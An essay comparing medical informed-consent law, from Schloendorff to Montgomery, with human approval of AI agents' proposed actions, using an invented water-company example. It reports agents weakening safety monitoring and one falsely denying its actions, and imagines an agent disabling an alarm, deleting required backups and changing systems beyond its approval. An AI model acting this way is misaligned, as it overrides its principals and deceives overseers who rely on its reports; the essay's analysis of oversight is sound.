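# Medical informed consent as a model for approving AI actions

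## What informed consent is, and why it is compared with approving AI actions

Informed consent is the permission that a person with decision-making capacity voluntarily gives for an intervention after hearing, and understanding, what matters to the decision. It is the core requirement of modern medical ethics, and most people encounter it as a talk with a doctor and a form to sign. In medicine, as elsewhere, one party often proposes something risky to another who knows far less and has to say yes or no without being able to judge the proposal fully. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps through software or machines, increasingly put people in this position by proposing actions for them to approve or refuse. Lawyers, doctors and philosophers have argued over medical consent for more than a century, so their doctrine is an obvious place to look for rules about approving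 AI actions.

### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. An operation that counts as treatment when the patient has permitted it would be an assault without that permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* calls this a legitimacy requirement, meaning that a substantial intervention on an adult with capacity is impermissible without their sufficiently informed and voluntary consent. This holds even when the intervention would help, when every doctor recommends it, or when the patient agreed last week but has since changed their mind. The main exceptions are trivial interventions, severe danger to third parties, and patients who lack capacity, for whom doctors rely on a proxy or an earlier written directive.

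People also consent to a particular action, described in a particular way. A patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to anything else the doctor might decide to do.

Accounts of informed consent usually name five elements. Disclosure means the doctor tells the patient about the procedure, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Understanding means the patient takes in what the doctor disclosed, which patients often fail to do. Capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate the particular choice. Voluntariness means nobody forces, threatens or manipulates the patient into an answer. Authorization is the patient's act of giving the doctor permission to go ahead.

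The reason a layperson should hold a veto over experts is not obvious. Plato thought the sick should submit to the physician's rule, and used this to argue against democracy. One modern reply is that the veto protects patients, who care more about their own good than any doctor does and know more about its non-medical parts. But doctors must also respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion on religious grounds, even when the patient may die, so protecting health cannot be the whole reason. Since the 1970s the leading answer has been autonomy, the patient's rule over their own life, but autonomy does not explain every case either. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a plain factual mistake, and there is no time to correct it. Such a refusal is hardly autonomous, yet doctors still may not restrain the patient and operate.

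The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses five further rationales for informed consent: preventing deceit and coercion, keeping the public's trust, respecting people's ownership of their bodies, protecting their sense of personal integrity, and keeping anyone from falling under another's arbitrary control, which philosophers call non-domination. None of them alone accounts for the whole practice, which probably rests on several at once.

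### A signature and an authorization

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a patient who substantially understands the proposal intentionally gives the doctor permission to proceed, free from anyone's control. Faden and Beauchamp emphasized permission because a patient who merely goes along with what the doctor has already decided has complied with a plan without authorizing it. The second is consent that is effective under the rules of a legal system or an institution, which require someone they recognise to sign the correct form before the procedure starts.

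Either kind of consent can occur without the other. A patient who signs a form unread just before surgery has met the hospital's requirement but authorized very little. A fifteen-year-old who fully understands an operation and wants it may authorize it in the full sense, even though a parent's signature is still legally required. Hospitals rely on the institutional kind because an administrator can check a signature but not a patient's state of mind. Approval of AI actions has the same weakness. A log can record that a named employee pressed "approve" and when, but the entry looks the same whether the employee studied the proposal for an hour or clicked to clear the screen.

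Silence is harder to treat as consent. Medicine accepts some unspoken consent, as when a patient sees a nurse approaching with a syringe and does not object. Critics of presumed consent argue that silence expresses agreement only where a convention gives it that meaning. An AI agent that proceeds unless someone objects within ten minutes would need such a convention, and the person who could object would have to know about it.

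### From permission to information

Legal histories of informed consent usually start with *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital*, decided by the Court of Appeals of New York in 1914. Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. Doctors found a lump and told her that they could not determine its character without examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but forbade any operation. She repeated this to the night nurse, who assured her that the preparation was the same for both. She also told the physician giving the gas, who said that giving it was his only duty. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a fibroid tumour. Gangrene developed in her left arm, and she lost several fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her account, but the appeal judges had to take it as true because the trial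 judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that any mentally sound adult is entitled "to determine what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in emergencies.

Schloendorff still lost. She had sued the hospital, and the Court of Appeals of New York held that it was not liable for the wrongs of its doctors because they were independent professionals. The opinion dealt only with permission, not with how much a patient must know for consent to be valid. A California appeal court addressed that question in 1957, in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees*. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had cramping legs and a suspected blockage of the aorta. Doctors injected a contrast dye into the aorta to photograph it, and he woke the next day with his legs paralysed. They admitted that they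 had not fully explained the procedure or its dangers. The court held that physicians are liable if they withhold facts a patient needs for an intelligent consent, or play down known dangers to obtain consent. Its opinion introduced the phrase "informed consent" into law. The court also left doctors some discretion over how much to say, since it was concerned that frightening news might do harm. For a time, the medical profession therefore largely decided what patients were told, until courts in cases such as *Canterbury* (1972) in the United States and *Montgomery* (2015) in Britain asked instead what a reasonable patient would want to know.

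### Approving what an AI agent proposes

In the AI case, a person gives an agent a goal, and the agent works out a plan. Before some steps, ideally those that would be hard to undo, the agent stops and shows the person what it intends to do. The person can approve, refuse or ask for changes. How much a single approval covers depends on where the designers put the stops. An agent that asks before every command may make hundreds of requests a day, which gives everyone involved a reason to have whole plans approved at once.

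Those plans are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put the time horizon of leading models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person several days, or about a working week according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's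 Worth of Human Work*. The doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and the agent usually works several times faster than the expert would. So an approver can receive, within a day or so, a single item that would have taken a skilled programmer days to produce. The approver can then either spend much longer checking the work than the agent spent doing it, or rely on the agent's summary.

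It is easy to read too much into these figures, which come mostly from software tasks. The headline number is based on a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in surgery. METR also warns that its tasks have tended to be cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. Faisal describes a new test in which models designed AI evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An agent in late 2026 may therefore write control software that its human approver could not write, but still judge poorly whether to install it. Doctors and patients divide the work in a similar way, since the doctor knows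 what the operation involves and a patient who plays the violin knows what a stiff hand would mean for them.

### The comparison

An invented water company example illustrates the comparison. An AI agent asks the company's operations manager to approve the agent's rewrite of the control software for 40 pumping stations, which serve 200,000 people. The agent estimates that the rewrite will cut the stations' energy use by 8% and carries a 1% chance of a supply failure lasting over a day. The manager's approval will decide whether the rewrite goes ahead, but the manager cannot follow the code and must rely on those two percentages and whatever else the agent chooses to explain.

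| In medicine | In approving AI actions | In the water company example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Principal: the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts and whose approval it seeks | The company, acting through its operations manager |
| Doctor | AI agent | The agent that rewrote the control software |
| Procedure | Action | Installing the rewrite at 40 stations |
| Illness | Status quo | The present software, without the 8% saving |

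The comparison in the last row is the weakest. A patient who declines an operation stays ill and often gets worse, which is why people accept alarming risks from surgery. A company that declines the rewrite keeps pumping water at its present cost, so it has less reason to accept a serious risk. Some situations are more like an illness, such as a failing power grid or a security hole that attackers have already found. The comparison in the first row is also flawed, because households would bear most of the harm from a supply failure and the manager has not asked any of them.

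Some of the reasons for requiring consent also apply better to AI actions than others. Ownership of one's body and personal integrity help explain why surgery requires consent, but they give no reason to require approval for an agent's work on a pumping station. Protection, trust and the prevention of deceit have clearer counterparts, since the agent may misjudge the company's interests, and an operator it has once misled will be slow to rely on it again. Non-domination, or freedom from arbitrary control, is seldom invoked by bioethicists but may apply more strongly here than in a hospital. The standard objection is that a doctor supervised too closely to mistreat anyone with impunity must still ask permission, so the duty must have some other basis. That objection is weaker for an agent whose supervisors cannot follow its work, because they cannot supervise it closely.

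In medical doctrine, a patient's refusal binds the doctor even when the patient knows too little to give valid consent, which requires all five elements. The veto therefore does not depend on how wide the gap in knowledge is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers patients who might one day refuse treatments that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had, and uses the case to show that protecting welfare cannot by itself justify the veto. Similarly, the manager can decline a rewrite of control software without understanding the software, and could still do so if the agent were ten times as capable.

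Informed consent rules were designed for a gap in expertise between a layperson and a trained professional. Other professionals can close much of that gap. A patient can get a second opinion, a court can call expert witnesses, and a colleague can read the notes. But if an AI agent is far more capable than any human, these helpers could judge its proposed actions little better than the manager asked to approve them. We therefore need to ask which parts of the doctrine would still work, and which have worked only because another person could check what the doctor said.

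## Acting beyond what was agreed: battery and negligence

A surgeon who performs a different operation from the one the patient agreed to has usually committed battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without valid permission. The patient does not have to prove injury or carelessness, and comparing the two operations takes little medical knowledge. A surgeon who performs the agreed operation but never mentioned its dangers has not committed battery. The patient can then sue only for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, including care in what one discloses. Approvals of AI actions can go wrong in the same two ways. An agent can do something its principal never approved, or it can do what the principal approved after failing to disclose the risks.

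### The wrong ear

The leading case on battery by a skilful surgeon is *Mohr v. Williams*, decided in Minnesota in 1905. In Judge Brown's account, Mohr consulted an ear specialist, Dr Williams, about her right ear. He found a large hole in the eardrum and a polyp behind it, and advised an operation to remove the polyp and some small bones that were probably diseased. He could not fully diagnose the left ear because foreign matter blocked his view, and Mohr went into hospital believing that it was healthy. Once she was unconscious, Williams examined the left ear again and found dead bone in it. The right ear was in better condition than he had expected. Mohr's family doctor, who was there at her request, confirmed the diagnosis of the left ear, and Williams then operated on that ear instead of the right. The court accepted that the operation was skilful and successful, although Mohr said that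 it had greatly impaired her hearing. A jury awarded her $14,322.50.

Williams argued that the family doctor had consented for Mohr by not objecting. Brown answered that Mohr had wanted her doctor there because she was afraid of the anaesthetic, and that there was no evidence she had authorized him to change the operation. Williams also argued that he had faced an emergency. Brown agreed that a surgeon may operate without consent on an unconscious accident victim, or treat a danger to life or health discovered during an authorized operation. But Williams had found the dead bone by separately examining the other ear, and a jury could reasonably doubt that it needed immediate surgery.

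Williams's remaining argument was that he had meant well and operated carefully, so he could not have committed an assault. Brown thought this "not without merit" but rejected it. A patient who agrees to an operation authorizes the surgeon "to the extent of the consent given, but no further", and without an emergency anything beyond that is unlawful whatever the surgeon's motives. Good faith and the benefit to the patient affect only how much the surgeon must pay. The trial judge had set aside the jury's award as excessive, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld that decision too, so the case went back for a new trial.

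### The right operation without a warning

The English case of *Chatterton v. Gerson* (1981) set a limit on claims in battery. *Valid consent to Medical Treatment* (Cave, 2020) reports that Mrs Chatterton had an operation to relieve intractable pain. The doctor performed it competently, but it left her leg permanently immobile, and nobody had warned her of that risk. Mr Justice Bristow held that her consent was still valid. A patient has to know only "in broad terms" what the doctor plans to do (quoted in Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Chatterton v Gerson*), provided the doctor does not withhold information in bad faith. A missing warning could support a claim only in negligence. Mrs Chatterton lost that claim too, because it required proof that she would have refused the operation if she had known of the risk.

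The law separates surgery on the wrong ear from failure to mention a risk of paralysis, though a patient might object just as strongly to either. In *Cobbs v. Grant*, Justice Mosk (1972) based the distinction on the doctor's intention. Ralph Cobbs had surgery for an ulcer, and his surgeon explained the operation but none of its inherent risks. His spleen was injured, which happens in about 5% of such operations, and the surgeon had to remove it because of internal bleeding. Cobbs then developed a new ulcer and lost half his stomach. Mosk reasoned that a doctor who performs a substantially different treatment deliberately departs from what the patient agreed to, whereas a doctor whose patient suffers an unlikely complication of the agreed treatment does not, though he may have been careless about what he disclosed.

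Mosk admitted that this was a close question. Some American courts had held that failing to warn a patient of a risk invalidated the patient's consent and made the operation a battery. A Pennsylvania court ruled this way in a 1966 case about a patient who had not been told that spinal surgery could cause paralysis.

The Supreme Court of Canada separated battery from negligence more firmly in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980). John Reibl had a massive stroke caused by competent surgery on an artery, eighteen months before he would have qualified for a lifetime pension. He said he would have delayed the surgery until he qualified if he had known the danger. The court held that failing to disclose a risk, "however serious", is negligence rather than battery unless the doctor secured consent by misrepresentation or fraud, a rule that *Structuring the Issues in Informed Consent* (Somerville, 1981) quotes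 at length.

Somerville, who taught law and medicine at McGill University, doubted that battery and negligence could be separated so clearly. A surgeon who does not mention that an operation will certainly sterilise the patient commits battery, because a person intends the inevitable results of what they do. Under the court's rule, a surgeon who does not mention a substantial chance of sterility is only negligent, though few patients would see much difference. Somerville proposed that deliberately concealing a serious and likely risk should also count as battery. Tan, in *Failure of medical advice* (1987), also thought the distinction was misplaced, and wanted it to depend on how much the doctor left out, not on whether the missing fact was a "risk". Tan quotes a Canadian judge who conceded in 1976 that the more probable a risk is, the more it looks like part of the operation itself.

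### What the patient has to prove

The choice between battery and negligence can decide who wins. Cave, Mosk, Somerville and Tan between them identify the main differences, though the details vary across England, Canada and the American states.

| | Battery | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The patient need not prove any injury | The patient must prove injury |
| Causation | The patient need not show that fuller information would have changed the decision | The patient must show that it would have |
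| Expert evidence | Unnecessary on what doctors usually disclose | Often necessary on what doctors usually disclose, and on the risks themselves |
| Proof of consent | Usually the doctor must prove that the patient consented | The patient must prove that the doctor disclosed too little |
| Damages | Cover direct harm, and may include a punitive sum | Cover only harm that was reasonably foreseeable |

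Mosk added that a doctor's malpractice insurance might not cover battery. Cave suspects that judges are also reluctant to say a doctor who has deceived nobody committed battery, because battery can be a crime.

A patient can win damages for a battery that may have saved her life. In *Malette v. Shulman* (Ontario Court of Appeal, 1990), the patient arrived at hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in her purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. Dr Shulman decided that she needed a transfusion to survive and gave her one. The trial judge found that he had acted competently and in good faith, and may well have saved her, but still awarded her $20,000 for mental distress. The appeal court upheld the award.

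In *Malette v. Shulman*, a comment on the trial judgment, Siebrasse (1989) called this result absurd. Malette would probably have died without the transfusion, so the court had in effect declared her $20,000 worse off than if she were dead. This is hard to fault as an account of compensation, but if doctors owed nothing whenever unwanted treatment worked, a refusal would have least force when they are most tempted to override it. The appeal judgment also shows how easily the line between battery and negligence blurs. Ten years after *Reibl*, the Ontario Court of Appeal wrote that a doctor who operates without giving the information needed for informed consent is liable in battery.

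### Surprises during surgery

A surgeon may find something unexpected while the patient is unable to answer questions. In the Nova Scotia case of *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia removed the patient's left testicle. According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, the testicle was badly damaged, and removing it was necessary to treat the hernia and protect the patient's health and possibly his life. The court dismissed the patient's claim. In a passage that Siebrasse quotes, Chief Justice Chisholm preferred "to put consent altogether out of the case" rather than assume that the patient had silently agreed. He relied on a surgeon's duty to act in a great emergency that nobody could have anticipated.

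The surgeon in *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949) lost his case after he tied a patient's fallopian tubes during a Caesarean. The procedure may have been medically advisable, but it was not urgent. Her husband had signed a general consent form, but it did not authorize sterilisation. Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy* reports that the court awarded her $3,000 but refused punitive damages because the surgeon had meant well. Both surgeons may have exercised sound medical judgment, but the cases differ because Murray could have decided for herself after she woke up.

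Some American judges gave surgeons more freedom. In *Bennan v. Parsonnet* (1912), a surgeon had repaired a rupture on the opposite side from the one the patient expected, and Judge Garrison declined to follow *Mohr*. He argued that before anaesthesia, a surgeon could consult the patient during the operation. Since that was no longer possible, the law should treat the surgeon as the patient's representative while the patient was unconscious, unless the patient had chosen someone else. This representative could not act against the patient's will, perform a different sort of operation or introduce risks of a kind the patient had not contemplated. Garrison thought the surgeon had respected those limits because the intestine, the muscle wall and the dangers are the same on both sides, and one could say much the same of the ears in *Mohr*.

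Chief Justice Barnhill went further in *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), where a North Carolina surgeon had punctured a patient's enlarged ovarian cysts while removing her appendix. He held that consent to major internal surgery is "general in nature" unless the patient says otherwise, so the surgeon may treat any abnormal condition near the original incision if good surgery requires it.

*Liability of a Surgeon for the Extension of an Authorized Operation*, a note in the *Duke Bar Journal* that year, objected that patients rarely know what good surgery includes, so surgeons would be setting the limits of their own authority. It also criticized the area around the incision as a boundary, since the cause of an illness may lie outside it and an organ the patient would want to keep may lie inside it. The note argued that it was more realistic to let surgeons do what was necessary to relieve the complaint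 that had brought the patient in, as long as they did not greatly increase the risk of a minor operation or deprive the patient of a working body part.

### Conditions and deception

A patient can settle some of these questions beforehand by attaching a condition to their consent. *Ashcraft v. King* (Johnson, 1991) was the appeal of Daisy Ashcraft, who had surgery for a curved spine in 1983, when she was about 16. Her mother testified that she had told the surgeon to use only blood donated by the family, and Ashcraft remembered him saying, "that's fine". The surgeon recalled discussing only whether family donation was possible. Several relatives gave blood, but the hospital used its general supply instead, and some of that blood carried HIV, for which no test yet existed. The trial judge let the jury consider only negligence, and the jury found for the surgeon, nine to three.

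Johnson sent the battery claim back for trial. The surgeon had argued that the source of the blood was a "collateral matter", separate from the operation. Johnson replied that a patient who expressly makes something a condition has made it a matter of primary importance. Ashcraft still had to show that breaking the condition had harmed her, which Cave says English law does not require.

Where the patient has set no condition, judges have to decide which facts were part of the act the patient agreed to. This is most visible when a doctor has lied. Johnson described two earlier Californian cases. In *Rains*, psychiatric patients agreed to beat each other up because the defendants had told them that this "sluggo therapy" would help. The court held that their consent was invalid because the beatings had no therapeutic value. In *Freedman*, a woman in labour accepted a drug that her doctor said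 would prevent infection, when its real purpose was to induce labour. Her consent remained valid because the drug was still a treatment.

Somerville explained such results by dividing the features of a medical act into basic ones, which make it the act it is, and collateral ones. A judge who moves a single feature from one group to the other can reverse the verdict. In *R. v. Bolduc and Bird* (1967), a doctor examined a woman while his friend watched, after telling her that the friend was a medical intern. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada found no assault, because she had agreed to the examination and the lie concerned only who the friend was. A lower-court judge had reasoned that she agreed to an examination in front of medically qualified people and did not receive one.

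Both descriptions of what the woman agreed to are accurate, and the same difficulty arises in *Mohr*. Mohr agreed to treatment for ear disease, to the removal of diseased bone from an ear, and to surgery on her right ear. Williams stayed within her consent under the first two descriptions but exceeded it under the third. Brown held him to the third, which was the narrowest. Garrison used a broader description of consent in a case where the rupture was on the unexpected side.

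### How far an instruction to an AI agent reaches

An instruction to an AI agent usually states a goal and leaves the means open. "Reduce our energy bill" is more like "cure my hernia" than "operate on my right ear". An agent that treats every useful step as permitted follows roughly the rule in the Duke note, but without that rule's limits on added risk and lost functions.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and company managers, has long dealt with open-ended instructions. An agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. That authority includes the steps needed to reach a stated goal. Somerville suggested a similar test for surgeons, under which consent covers whatever a reasonable physician would have thought it covered, unless the physician knew it was narrower.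 Both tests require a belief to be reasonable as well as sincere. Dr Shulman honestly doubted that the card in his patient's purse expressed her current wishes, but he lost because the evidence gave him no rational basis for the doubt.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this might be a benign kind of over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Whether the agents had actual authority does not depend on why they acted this way. A company that monitors its agents wants the monitoring to work, and a routine instruction gives an agent no reasonable ground for thinking otherwise. Similarly, in *Mohr*, Williams's good intentions did not give him permission.

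Other cases will be less clear, because what it is reasonable to believe depends on background knowledge. A broker who has spent a year in an office has learned many things that nobody wrote down. An AI agent may know far more than the broker about the trade in general but very little about that office.

A principal could try to avoid the problem by approving everything in advance, as hospitals have tried to do. One Canadian consent form covered any further procedure the surgeon considered "necessary or desirable". Somerville doubted that such vague words could extend a patient's consent, although a patient who understood them might be giving up the right to hear more. The same doubt applies when a manager tells an agent to do whatever it takes.

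AI agents also lack the surgeon's strongest justification for going beyond what was agreed. Garrison and Barnhill gave surgeons extra freedom because the patient was unconscious, but an agent's principal can usually answer a message. An agent that finds something unexpected can therefore stop and ask, unless waiting would cause serious harm, as in *Marshall v. Curry*. Constant questions would make the agent much less useful, so it helps if the approval states which kinds of surprise require a pause.

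### A different operation at the pumping stations

Suppose the water company's agent, while installing its approved rewrite of the control software, also lowers the water pressure at night, which saves more electricity but leaves some top-floor flats without water. If the manager approved "cutting energy use", the agent has done what it was supposed to do. If the manager approved "new control software", the approval might cover the pressure as one of the software's settings. But if the manager approved "software that delivers the same water service with less electricity", the agent has performed a different operation from the one approved.

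The manager cannot solve this by approving an exact description, because the only exact description is the code, which the manager cannot follow. *Chatterton* requires only broad terms, and a useful description could tell the manager, in terms they understand, which stations and functions the agent will change, whether staff will still be able to run the pumps by hand, and whether they can restore the old software.

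Some breaches would then be easy to recognise. An agent that changes a weak password it notices on the billing system is like the surgeon who operated on the other ear, even if the new password is better. An agent that switches off the low-pressure alarm because it keeps interrupting the installation is like a surgeon who removes a working organ. If the manager insisted on keeping a copy of the old software at every station and the agent deletes the copies to save space, it has broken a condition like Ashcraft's, even if the new software never fails.

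A supply failure caused by the approved rewrite falls under negligence. The agent has done what the manager approved, so the manager's complaint would be that it failed to mention the 1% risk or described it carelessly. The loss of manual control is harder to classify. If the rewrite is certain to remove it, then on Somerville's view the loss is part of the act, and a manager who did not know about it has not approved that act. If the rewrite has only a one-in-five chance of removing it, the loss would be an undisclosed risk under *Reibl*, though the manager might reasonably see it as part of what the rewrite does.

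The law of battery protects people's bodies, but a similar rule for pumping stations would suit a manager who cannot judge the agent's work. The company could treat an unapproved change as a breach before any harm occurred, without asking an expert whether the change was wise. It would need records of what the manager approved and what the agent changed. The record of changes would have to come from a source other than the agent, since one of the OpenAI agents falsely denied what it had done.

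## Which risks must be disclosed

An operation carries more risks than any doctor could list, so courts have had to decide which ones a patient must hear about. Many courts once left this to the medical profession but now require doctors to disclose every material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding. An AI agent writing a one-page request for approval has a similar choice between mentioning the risks that such requests usually mention and those that the person reading it would want to know about.

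### The professional standard

English lawyers call the professional standard the *Bolam* test, after a case a jury decided in 1957. Bolam was a voluntary psychiatric patient who had electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. They gave him no relaxant drug and did not hold him down, and the convulsions fractured his hip sockets. He complained about both omissions and about not being warned. The doctor who recommended the treatment testified that he told patients about "some slight risks" but not about catastrophic ones. According to *A responsible body of medical men*, an account of the trial by the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, Bolam's expert always warned patients of the hazards, while several others thought it unnecessary to mention fractures. One psychiatrist said that full details "may drive a patient away".

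Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. The rule is sensible for choosing between treatments, since good doctors disagree and a jury can hardly settle the dispute. When applied to warnings about risks, it allowed a doctor to say very little and wait for questions, provided enough respectable colleagues did the same.

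In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether the rule should cover warnings at all. Mrs Sidaway had persistent pain in her arms and shoulder. In 1974 a neurosurgeon, Murray Falconer, worked within three millimetres of her spinal cord to free a nerve, and the operation left her partly paralysed. Experts put the combined risk of damage to a nerve root or the cord at 1% to 2%, and the risk to the cord alone at under 1%. Falconer died before the trial, so the judge had to infer from Falconer's usual practice what he had told her. The judge concluded that Falconer had probably mentioned the risk to the nerve root but not to the cord, and had not told her that she could do without the operation. Her own expert conceded that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would have said no more.

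All five Law Lords rejected her claim, but they disagreed about why. Lord Diplock applied *Bolam* without qualification. He thought the only effect a warning could have was to deter patients from treatment their doctor believed they needed, so deciding what to say was part of a doctor's skill. He admitted that a judge, as "a highly educated man of experience", would want to know the risks of his own operation, but said patients who felt the same could ask. Lord Bridge kept *Bolam* as the main rule but let judges override the profession where a warning was obviously necessary, as with the 10% risk of a stroke in *Reibl*. Lord Templeman thought the danger of operating so near the spine was obvious, and required separate warnings only of special dangers.

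Lord Scarman rejected the *Bolam* test for warnings about risk. He reasoned that doctors cannot settle among themselves which risks matter to patients, because a doctor is concerned with health and pain relief, while a patient also has a family, a job and values that the doctor may know nothing about. He still found against Mrs Sidaway because her evidence had not shown that a prudent patient would consider a risk of under 1% significant. Brooke (2015), in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, credited Scarman's speech with starting English law towards a patient's "right to know".

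### Canterbury and the definition of a material risk

Scarman took his test from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In December 1958, Jerry Canterbury, aged 19, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. Dr William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and told him he needed a laminectomy, in which the surgeon removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what this involved. His mother telephoned from West Virginia to ask whether the operation was serious, and Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation". She signed a consent form when she reached Washington, after the operation.

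The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed while trying to urinate with nobody to help him. Within hours he could not move his legs. A second operation restored some movement, but at the trial in 1968 he still needed crutches and was incontinent. Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis, even without a fall. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients about this risk because it might put them off surgery they needed or upset them enough to spoil the result. The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide, and Canterbury appealed.

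Judge Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, gave several reasons for not letting medical custom decide what doctors must tell patients. He doubted that much of a custom existed. Doctors who testified to one might only be giving their own opinions, and a court could mistake the lack of any practice for an agreed practice of silence. Patients also differ too much for a general habit to justify keeping a fact from a particular patient. A profession's customs are good evidence of how to use its special skills, but deciding whether someone should hear about a risk of paralysis often takes no medical skill. Robinson also argued that if the decision belongs to the patient, doctors cannot control how much the patient knows when making it.

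Robinson did not require doctors to disclose every risk, which he thought unrealistic and mostly useless to patients. He thought doctors should ideally disclose whatever the individual patient would find important, but they cannot read minds, and it would be unfair to judge them with hindsight. So he based the standard on a reasonable person in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position. A risk is material if that person would probably give weight to it, alone or as part of a "cluster of risks", when deciding whether to refuse the treatment.

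A risk can be significant even if it would not change the patient's decision by itself. Robinson rejected a narrower rule, under which doctors would disclose only risks that would make the patient refuse, because a patient who would accept either of two risks alone might refuse both together. Significance depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be significant. Doctors can leave out dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection, and those the patient has already discovered. But they cannot wait for the patient to ask about risks, since a patient may be too confused, overawed or ashamed to do so.

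The appeal court sent the case back for a new trial, and Canterbury lost again. An obituary in the Valley News reports that he had chosen to have another laminectomy between the trials, which seemed to discredit his claim that he would have refused the first. The comparison was weak, since he was already paralysed and had less to lose. A patient who should have been warned must still prove that the warning would have changed the decision, so the jury's verdict does not count against Robinson's definition. American states have since split roughly evenly between his standard and the professional one.

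### A risk of one in 14,000

In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia applied similar reasoning to a far smaller risk. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. In 1984 Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. The eye did not improve, and she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye, which destroyed its sight. This condition follows about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more when the eye has an old penetrating injury, as hers did.

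Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it. But she never asked whether surgery on one eye could affect the other, and some doctors testified that only this exact question would have called for an answer about sympathetic ophthalmia. The judges found that opinion "curious" and upheld her award of $808,564.38. They pointed out that a patient's questions should make no difference under *Bolam*, because they do not change what the profession thinks proper to disclose. Yet most of the Law Lords in *Sidaway* had accepted that doctors should answer questions truthfully.

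The High Court of Australia therefore added a second test to the definition. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. Whitaker's case arguably met both tests, because anyone with one good eye might worry about losing it in an operation they did not need. A patient with two good eyes who feared blindness more than death would have to rely on the second test, and would need to have given the doctor some sign of that fear.

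### Montgomery

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) brought both parts of the test into British law. Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders stick. Staff can resolve about 70% of cases by pushing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. The court put the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm at about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord at less than 0.1%.

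Montgomery's obstetrician, Dr Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was large but not that his shoulders might get stuck. McLellan considered the risk of grave harm to the baby very small. She testified that if she mentioned it, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she did not think was in mothers' interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about specific risks. When she gave birth in October 1999, the baby's shoulder got stuck, and he was delivered 12 minutes after his head appeared. Lack of oxygen gave him cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and the delivery also paralysed one arm.

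The Scottish courts twice ruled against her. They held that the relevant risk was the very small chance of grave injury to the baby, and that her worries had been too general to require an answer. The UK Supreme Court disagreed because shoulder dystocia is itself an emergency. It causes heavy bleeding in 11% of affected mothers and severe tears in 3.8%, and as a last resort the doctor may cut through the joint at the front of the pelvis. A mother might well want to avoid all this even if her baby would almost certainly be unharmed. The risk was about one in ten if the doctor counted shoulder dystocia, but less than one in a thousand if the doctor counted only grave injury to the baby.

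The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks and any reasonable alternatives. (It settled which alternatives count as reasonable in *McCulloch* in 2023.) It abandoned the *Bolam* test for warnings, partly because the test excused differences between doctors that came from how much they respected patients rather than from disagreement about medicine. Lady Hale, who agreed with the result, suspected that McLellan's reason for not warning Montgomery was not purely medical. It looked to her like a judgment that vaginal birth was morally preferable. McLellan was free to argue for that view, but only after giving Montgomery the information she needed to disagree with it.

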